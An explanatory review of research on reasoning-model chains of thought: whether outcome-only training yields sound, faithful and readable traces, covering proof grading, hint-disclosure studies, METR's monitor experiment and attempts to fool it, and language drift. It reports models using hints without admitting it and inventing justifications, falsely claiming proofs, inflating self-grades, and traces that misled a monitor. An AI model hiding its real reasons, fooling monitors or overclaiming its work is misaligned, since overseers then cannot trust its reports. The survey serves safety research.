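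The sound trace here is 7, 1, 5. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can't solve the puzzle in one step for chains of every length, so it has to write something before it answers. But it doesn't have to write the sound trace. It could move back and forth along the correct chain any number of times and still receive full reward when it reached the end.

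Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training avoids this if a fixed share of the training questions start within a few steps of the end of a chain. A simple one-layer transformer then learns to take the correct next step with a probability as close to 1 as you like, in a time that grows only with the square of the chain's length. It also does this from starting points further from the end than any in its training. The proof also requires the remaining questions to start far from the end, but experiments worked without this condition, and they think it is a by-product of their method.

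If all the training questions start far from the end, the model learns almost nothing, even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant number, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step. With two steps to go, it avoids jumping 81% of the time, so the reward depends largely on whether those steps were good. With 50 steps to go, it avoids jumping only about 0.5% of the time, so nearly every reward is random and unrelated to the early steps.

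This fits Wen and colleagues' theorem. Sound traces still receive more reward than unsound ones on the long chains, but they are so rare that the difference hardly changes the model.

The same thing seems to happen in a real language model. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding it for a correct final answer and for following the output format. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2% and a mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, a language model examined 100 correct solutions and classed 98 as following the natural method of tracing the chain back and then calculating forwards.

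So outcome rewards can produce sound reasoning, not just better guesses. But the proof covers a one-layer network that starts with a slight preference for moving forwards, and the puzzle, unlike many exam questions, has no shortcut that works more than half the time.

### Grading proofs as well as answers

Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning is sound by asking for complete proofs and grading every step. Graders usually read only the final proof and not the trace before it, so a model could reach a result through a bad trace and then write a sound proof of it. If its proofs are bad, however, there is some reason to doubt the reasoning behind its correct answers elsewhere.

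In 2025, models often gave correct answers to inequality problems without sound proofs. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequality problems, some of which ask for the best possible bound. A simple example is finding the largest C for which a² + b² ≥ C × ab for all positive a and b. A model that tries a = b = 1 and answers 2 is right, but it hasn't shown that the inequality holds for any other values. One judge model marked the final answers, and four more checked the steps for different kinds of fault. Accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when the steps had to pass too, and OpenAI's o1 got less than 10% of the problems fully right.

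Petrov and colleagues had 11 reasoning models try each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Every problem requires a proof, and two of four human graders independently marked each proof out of 7 against a prepared scheme. The graders had all been in their country's olympiad team or in the final selection for it, and had practised on problems from the year before.

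The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or less. The most common faults were in the logic, and o3-mini in particular often skipped an essential step as "trivial". Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models' answers almost always included a claim to have solved it.

Some of the mistakes looked like habits from outcome-only training. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem didn't call for one. On a problem that asked for all valid values of k, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number qualifies, but its reasoning then became muddled and it boxed only the number 2.

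Those scores are now well out of date. *MathArena* (2025), from a project that tests models on new competitions, still reported scores below 40% for every model it tested on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with their own systems that year. By May 2026, the same project's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reported 98.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO. The table compares proofs with final-answer competitions, and its last column shows results from a test with false statements.

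| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The gap between scores on final answers and on olympiad proofs has closed for the best models but not for all. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.3% on answers and 47.0% on proofs. The two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable, because the problems differ and the final-answer set includes some that no model available in August 2025 solved. The USAMO also has only six problems, too few to rank models reliably.

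Results from other competitions support the same conclusion. The official jury of the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, gave a score of 86% to proofs by a DeepSeek model working inside a program that organised its attempts. That was enough for a place among the top three humans. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced in July 2026 a perfect score on that year's IMO, which only seven of 666 human contestants achieved. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had graded the solutions. An investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, but he ran the test himself and informally, so it deserves less weight.

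We can't credit all of this to outcome rewards, because developers can also train models with graders that score proofs. They rarely publish enough to show how much each kind of training contributed.

### How far to trust the graders

Petrov and colleagues tested language models as graders in 2025 and found that they graded poorly. Human graders gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. The most accurate grader, o4-mini, was biased towards proofs from OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points than the human marks would justify.

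Graders have improved a lot since then. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a jury of three models, and people then reviewed every solution. The jury gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 46.4%, and its score after the review was 47.0%. Individual graders were less dependable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude 66.1%, and it gave its own proofs 85.7% when their reviewed score was 74.4%. GPT-5.4, however, matched the reviewed scores almost exactly.

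*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), from October, is less encouraging. Most of the leading models came close to the human grade, but even the strongest seldom matched it exactly. The results may differ from MathArena's partly because MathArena's reviewers checked existing grades, which makes agreement easier than marking a proof from scratch. Exact marks matter less if you only want to know whether a proof is acceptable. On that question, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight models agreed with the reference grades as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a proof let through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones.

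Checking proofs in research mathematics still requires people. For its June 2026 test of models on unpublished research problems, the First Proof project paid experts to spend two days together at Harvard grading the models' proofs. According to Scientific American, reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more.

The false statements in the table show why a high olympiad score doesn't establish that a model's reasoning is sound. MathArena's researchers took results from recent papers, altered them so that they were false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed the problem or admitted that it had no proof. The grader only had to decide whether the model claimed a proof, which is much easier than checking one, and it was almost perfectly accurate when checked manually. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2% on the olympiad, claimed to prove about 62% of the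 false statements. These were research-level claims and so harder than olympiad problems, but every one of those claimed proofs must contain an error, because a false statement has no sound proof.

Olympiad problems never test whether a model will claim to prove a false statement, because the statement to prove is always true. A proof checker would catch every such error, but the models can't yet write many proofs in a form that it accepts. When MathArena asked for formal proofs of 41 research-level results in Lean, a language with its own proof checker, the best models proved 17% of them.

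## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

Even if every step of a trace is sound, the model may not have used the trace to reach its answer, or the trace may leave out a reason for that answer. Researchers test the first possibility by cutting or altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. They test the second by adding something to the question that could influence the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

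### Cutting the trace short

The simplest test is to cut the model's reasoning short and see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter chat model reason through multiple-choice questions. They then cut each trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the answer stays the same no matter how early the cut comes, the model didn't need the rest of the trace. The traces averaged four sentences, which is very short by current standards.

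How often the trace changed the answer depended heavily on the questions. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the trace. In one question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population owns at least four. They changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and wrongly chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using its trace. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the trace made little difference, so its benefit didn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

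A model can depend on its trace even when the trace barely improves its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other question set except AQuA. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion weights depended on its traces more than smaller or larger models from the same family did. The larger models may have depended on theirs less because they could answer more of the questions without writing anything.

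An unchanged answer in this test shows that the model didn't need its trace, but the model may still have used it. In the same way, someone who added up a bill on paper might have been able to get the same total in their head.

### Two scores for a trace

That model came before reasoning models, so results from it can't show what outcome-only training does to a trace. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with two scores.

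Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of the truncation test. It tracks how likely the model is to give its final answer after each token of the trace. Let p_k be the probability of that answer when the model sees the question and the first k tokens of the trace, and let p_T be the probability when it sees all T tokens. Then:

> CIR = [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T

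JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or some other one, so the formula is short:

> JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2
>
> H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 in units called nats, when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. These are three invented traces of four tokens each:

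| Trace | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer already likely at the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Answer becomes likely along the way | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Answer likely only after the last token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

In the bottom row, H(0.5) is 0.693, and H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.325, so each of the first three cuts contributes 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The last contributes nothing, so the average over the four cuts is about 0.28 nats.

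Because CIR is an average over tokens, it also depends on where in the trace the answer becomes likely. In a trace of 100 tokens where the answer's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the tenth token, CIR is below 0.04, even though the model needed those ten tokens. A model that solves a problem quickly and then spends a long time checking its work would have a low CIR, as if it had hardly used its trace.

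Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could reach an answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to a separate verifier model, GPT-4o-mini. They ask it to follow the trace to an answer, once with the original question and once without it.

> SR = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

A reader should be able to get the answer from a complete trace without seeing the question. For example, a reader can get a = 22 from a trace that contains "91a = 2002", but not from one that contains only a plan to isolate a, because the equation is missing. A low SR is better evidence that something is missing than a high SR is that the trace is complete, because a trace can skip steps and still make the answer obvious.

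### What outcome-only training did to the scores

Yu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that could follow instructions but had no RLVR training. They trained it on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. The tasks included geometry, simple equations, small sudokus and rearranging grids of numbers.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. The low scores probably don't come from the model finding the answer early and then checking it at length, because they tended to occur with short traces. On the small sudokus, the model would restate the rules, say it was going to deduce the missing numbers, and then give the completed grid. On one kind of number puzzle, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a placeholder copied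 from its instructions.

Higher accuracy didn't reliably bring better traces. Both scores rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell 63% of the time. Tasks that began with low scores rarely recovered.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason in writing on many of these tasks, so they trained it again with instructions to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version that wrote traces did about 5 points worse on average than the one that answered immediately. Where at least one score had ended high, it did about 18 points better. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on how anyone scores a trace. On the low-scoring tasks, the model had learned to do the work internally and didn't need the trace, and the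 reward did nothing to improve or remove it.

On harder problems the trend reversed. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Training can make traces matter more to the answer while leaving some of them unsound. Yu and colleagues print one such trace from the trained model, on a question about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model instead calculated the area of a different shape, a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, and also got 4.5.

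### Two ways to raise the scores

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train the model on good traces before RLVR began. They took eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions as if for a student. The small model learned to imitate these traces, without the final answers, and then went through the usual outcome-only training.

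| Example traces | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of examples. Even two examples visibly raised the scores, which suggests that the small model could reason usefully in writing on these tasks but rarely did.

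Their other remedy added one of the scores to the reward, so that the total became:

> reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or outcome reward + β × CIR

With α and β set to 1, the traces improved on both scores, whichever one was in the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version of SR that deletes any paraphrase of the question, and the traces still improved.

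A better score still doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In one printed trace, the model trained with SR was looking for the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of five ones and six zeros alternate. It compared two patterns, decided that each needed ten swaps, and concluded that the minimum was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". The trace is concrete and easy to follow, but its reasoning makes no sense. This remedy also requires grading the trace, which many safety researchers want developers to avoid.

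It is uncertain how far these results apply to leading models. The largest model in the study had 7 billion weights, traces were limited to 1,024 tokens, and most of the tasks were synthetic puzzles that a small network can partly learn to solve without working through the steps. With the 7-billion model, SR generally rose during training, although CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. The study shows that outcome rewards can leave a trace unused, but not how often this happens when a large model works on a problem too hard to solve without written reasoning.

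### Traces with the wrong maze in them

Even if a trace helps a model answer, its words may not help in the way a reader would assume. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has argued this strongly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm, so a program could check every line.

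A* explores the cells of a maze in order of a simple estimate:

> f = g + h

g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. Suppose a cell at (3, 4) is five steps from the start and the goal is at (6, 8). Then g is 5, h is (6 − 3) + (8 − 4) = 7, and the algorithm's record would contain the line "create 3 4 c5 c7". The algorithm adds a similar line when it has finished with a cell.

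Models trained on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models solved mazes about as well as those trained on correct traces, and did better on kinds of maze that the training data didn't include. When the group applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, accuracy rose but the validity of the traces didn't, and in some cases it fell. The length of a trace also had little to do with how hard the maze was.

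The maze results are a good reason not to assume that the correctness of a trace is connected with the correctness of the answer, or that a longer trace means more effort. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) makes the general point that people assume both because the tokens look like English.

The maze experiments are weaker evidence about models that learned from ordinary text. The maze models had no such training, and the swapped data gave them no reason to connect the trace with the maze. A language model has read a lot of text in which "24% of 30%" leads to 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, so in that case it was using the written step as it appeared to. The maze experiments show that a model can learn to solve problems with meaningless traces, but whether a particular large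 model does so has to be tested separately.

### Hints that the model uses but doesn't mention

A model can follow its trace closely and still leave out why it went in that direction. The best-known test of this is a study from Anthropic by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in April 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their results and repeats the test on other models. It works like this:

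1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a particular option.
3. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its trace.

The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint. In one, a Stanford professor favoured option A. In another, the question came with data fields, one of which contained the answer. In a third, the model saw grading code that accepted only A, and in a fourth, it was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The other two were a visual pattern and an appeal to consistency.

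Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further outcome-based training raised the disclosure rate a little before the improvement levelled off.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The models learned to do this but mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases, and they often made up a justification for the wrong answer. Young concludes that outcome-based training actively separates a model's behaviour from its stated reasoning. That goes a little further than the figures support, since a rate that stays below 2% shows that training failed to produce disclosure, not that it removed any. Training rewarded the models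 for exploiting the hint whether or not they disclosed it.

### The same test on newer models

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most released in late 2025 or early 2026. The test used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of these. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

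So low disclosure isn't an inevitable result of training a model to reason. But disclosure varied greatly with the kind of hint. Across all the models, it was lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5%, and next lowest for sycophancy hints, such as the professor's opinion, at 53.9%. The contrast was even sharper in a related experiment that Young describes, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a hint that conflicted with the model's own working gave it more to write about.

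The exact percentages should be read with caution. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three different methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Comparing the rates in *Lie to Me* with the original 25% and 39% therefore mixes differences between models with differences in scoring. The paper is also a single-author preprint.

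A keyword search found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. Another possible explanation is that the models just write short answers. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of these acknowledgements.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test without them, which looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably isn't the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better on such tests than other models, but they still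 sometimes failed.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues used results like these to argue that researchers had been too quick to treat traces as explanations. They estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to make a model interpretable. Of 27 papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 did so.

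In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava disagree with how people use the hint tests. A network's computation is spread across billions of numbers, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. They would call a trace that omits the hint incomplete, and unfaithful only if what it does contain doesn't match the computation. For example, the model that answered B because a user said "I think it's B" argued for B from electron counts. The remark may have led the model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments may then have produced the answer. In that case, the trace contains part of the real cause.

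To test this, they repeated the hint study on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and found that at least 80% of the traces failed it. They then ran two other tests on the failed traces. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% of cases in one setting. They also trained a model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

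Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a trace:

> direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)
>
> indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

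The "hinted trace" is the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint, and each effect is an average over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and trace. The probability rises to 0.35 if you add the hint but keep the original trace, and to 0.50 if you keep the original question but swap in the hinted trace. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

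Zaman and Srivastava used only traces that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every question set. When the answer was in the data fields, the direct effect was usually larger, which fits the idea that the model took the answer and then rationalised it. In the larger reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of those data fields was negative, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

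This is good evidence that a trace can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. But I don't think this makes such a trace an adequate explanation. If the professor's remark leads the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B, someone reading the argument still doesn't know about the remark, which is what they most need to know.

They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, using the same kind of formula as Pass@K. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b got close to 90% with 16 traces, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the other kinds of hint, more traces hardly raised the chance for any of the three.

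The 90% is less impressive than it seems, because if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally gets one trace. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints are evidence against luck, but the results would also be nearly flat if each trace had a close to zero chance of mentioning those hints.

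The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the traces it flagged didn't mention the hint, and it missed most of those that did. The dots and forgetting tests led to the same conclusions when repeated on traces that didn't contain the hint's words.

### When the model has to write it down

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a more practical reply to the hint studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025). METR treats the trace as a scratchpad and asks when a model needs one. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" immediately, without needing to write about it. But if a model can't plan a complicated piece of sabotage without a scratchpad, some of the plan should appear in the trace.

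METR tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, because guessing can make the original test unfair. In one check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 questions wrong on its first attempt and 16 of those right on its second, without any hint. A hint study might count those 16 as cases where the model secretly used the hint. (Anthropic later corrected for random guessing, but METR doubts that the correction covers a model that has ruled out one or two options.)

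METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how hard each one was by asking each model to solve it without writing a trace. METR counted a clue as trivial for a model that solved it at least 99% of the time this way, and as needing a trace for a model that solved it at most 1% of the time. The three kinds of hint that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model. In a harder clue, the answer might be 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

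Among 21,272 runs with clues that models needed a trace to use, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked it out. But the standard was generous. A model could claim to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7, and its trace would pass because it includes all the steps from the clue to the answer. When METR counted a clue as disclosed only if the model admitted to using it, disclosure was unreliable even for difficult clues.

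METR argues that a monitor can detect when a model used a clue even if the trace doesn't admit it. METR used OpenAI's o3 as the monitor, gave it the problem, the trace and the output, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had really solved the problem. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues. Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would fool the monitor, but they failed, mostly because the prompts made the traces so strange. For example, one prompt had the model talk like a caveman and claim to feel the answers from the trees and stars.

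The experiment made the monitor's task easier in some ways. METR had to tell the models forcefully to use the clues, because otherwise they often ignored them. The runs with clues also used problems that the model couldn't solve, while the runs without clues used easier ones, so the monitor may have detected differences other than the use of clues. Clearing 96.2% of honest runs isn't enough if cheating is rare. With one cheating run in every thousand, the monitor would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

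METR limits its claim to behaviour that requires some reasoning. A model screening job applications can give less weight to those from a certain group without reasoning about it in writing, so the trace may contain no sign of it. The claim also covers only models that need to write out their reasoning to do a difficult task, which depends on how much they can do without a trace.

A more recent result shows that access to the trace can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to monitor another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the record of actions, and 51% when it was also given the full trace. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of cases or explain the increase. The reasons in GPT-6 Astra's trace may have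 led the monitor to classify violations as acceptable.

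## Does outcome-only training make reasoning unreadable?

A monitor can only use a reasoning trace that it can follow. Outcome-only training does not directly reward readable reasoning, and some reasoning models have mixed languages, repeated odd words or produced strings of nonsense before giving a clear answer. It is less certain how common this is, how much of it comes from training, and whether the strange text helps the model.

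### What could push a trace away from plain prose

An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable. Suppose three outputs add up the primes below 20. One explains each addition in a sentence, another contains only "2 3 5 7→17, 11 13→41, 17 19→77", and the last alternates between English and Chinese. All three end in 77, so they get the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't correct a drift toward unreadable traces that starts for some other reason, though it doesn't by itself make such traces more likely.

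The drift could start by accident. If a model repeats a word five times in a solution that is correct, every token in the solution gets the same positive advantage, so the repetition becomes slightly more likely. The effect cancels out if the model repeats itself just as often in wrong solutions, but not if the repetition tends to follow good reasoning. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

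Meta's researchers saw this happen while training a coding model. According to *CWM* (2025), gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could increase again, especially in long software engineering tasks, because some outputs that contained gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. Meta stopped the increase by rejecting any output with a token that was both rare in general and very improbable when the model wrote it (less than about one chance in a million).

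Penalties on length could also make traces harder to read. Every token costs money to produce, so a developer may subtract something for each one. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes an experiment on a Llama model with one billion weights, which used this reward:

> reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

After 50 training steps, the average response to GSM8K's word problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the formula, the average reward still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21, because shorter responses raised it more than the drop in accuracy lowered it.

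A more capable model might keep its accuracy by inventing a shorthand. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from the SPAR research programme, describes an unsuccessful attempt to make a model with 7 billion weights do this by rewarding it for keeping to a token budget. With a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped calculating. Asked by how many metres one runner beat another in a 200-metre race, it wrote that the speeds were known and the result was 14, when the correct answer is 56. When the researchers lowered the budget gradually, the traces stayed mostly legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

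Asking for more text may be riskier. A commenter on the SPAR project trained a small Qwen model on prediction-market questions and penalised traces whose length was too far from 1,000 tokens. The model began to ramble in sentences that barely made sense, and higher targets made this worse. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it is plausible that a model with nothing useful to add would pad its trace with filler.

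Finally, plain prose in one language may not be the best medium for the model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the mathematical term "undefined". In the model studied, the English word takes one token, while either of two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. A model reasoning in Chinese might therefore do better switching to English for that word. A private shorthand could have the same advantage if one familiar word came to stand for a longer idea. The text could also contain encoded reasoning, which is information that the model can use but a reader can't see.

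### What keeps traces readable

Reasoning models start with a strong habit of writing like people, because they first learned to predict enormous amounts of human text. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model writes, so a private language would have to start as rare accidents. 1a3orn also points out that ordinary words already carry fine distinctions, such as the difference between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one. It isn't obvious why a model would invent a code instead of using them.

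The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model helps too. For a single token, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* comes to:

> penalty = r − ln r − 1, where r = probability under the reference copy / probability under the current model

If the two models agree, r is 1 and the penalty is 0. If the current model gives an odd token a 50% chance and the reference copy gives it 0.1%, r is 0.002 and the penalty is about 5.2. But DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps the penalty limited the speed of the model's drift more than the total drift. Meta used no such penalty for its coding model.

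Developers can also fine-tune the model on readable examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1 with thousands of traces in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some were traces from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. The model then starts reinforcement learning with readable reasoning, but that reasoning can still become less readable as training continues.

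### Mixed languages and DeepSeek's remedy

R1-Zero had no such examples to start from, and its traces sometimes combined English and Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

> language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

If the target language was English, a 200-word trace with 190 English words would get a language score of 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. Even a small difference in the score can have a large effect, because GRPO compares outputs within a group. Suppose four outputs are correct, three entirely in English and one 95% English. Their rewards then differ only in the language score, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the mixed output an advantage of about −1.7.

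DeepSeek reported that the language reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion weights, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The reward only measures which language the words belong to, so a trace of English nonsense would score 1.

Li and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which language mixing begins. They gave related models the 500 MATH500 problems in Chinese and counted how many responses switched between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

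| Model | Latest kind of training | Responses that switched language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human-approved examples and feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human-approved examples and feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% |

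RLVR seems to increase language mixing, though by very different amounts. When the problems were in English, all of these models switched languages in fewer than 1% of responses, so the switching is mostly into English. Strangely, R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 not to mix them. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek picked tokens partly at random.

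They also examined another model at several points during reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training went on. Within a group, responses that mixed languages were more often correct than those that didn't, so GRPO would reinforce the mixing.

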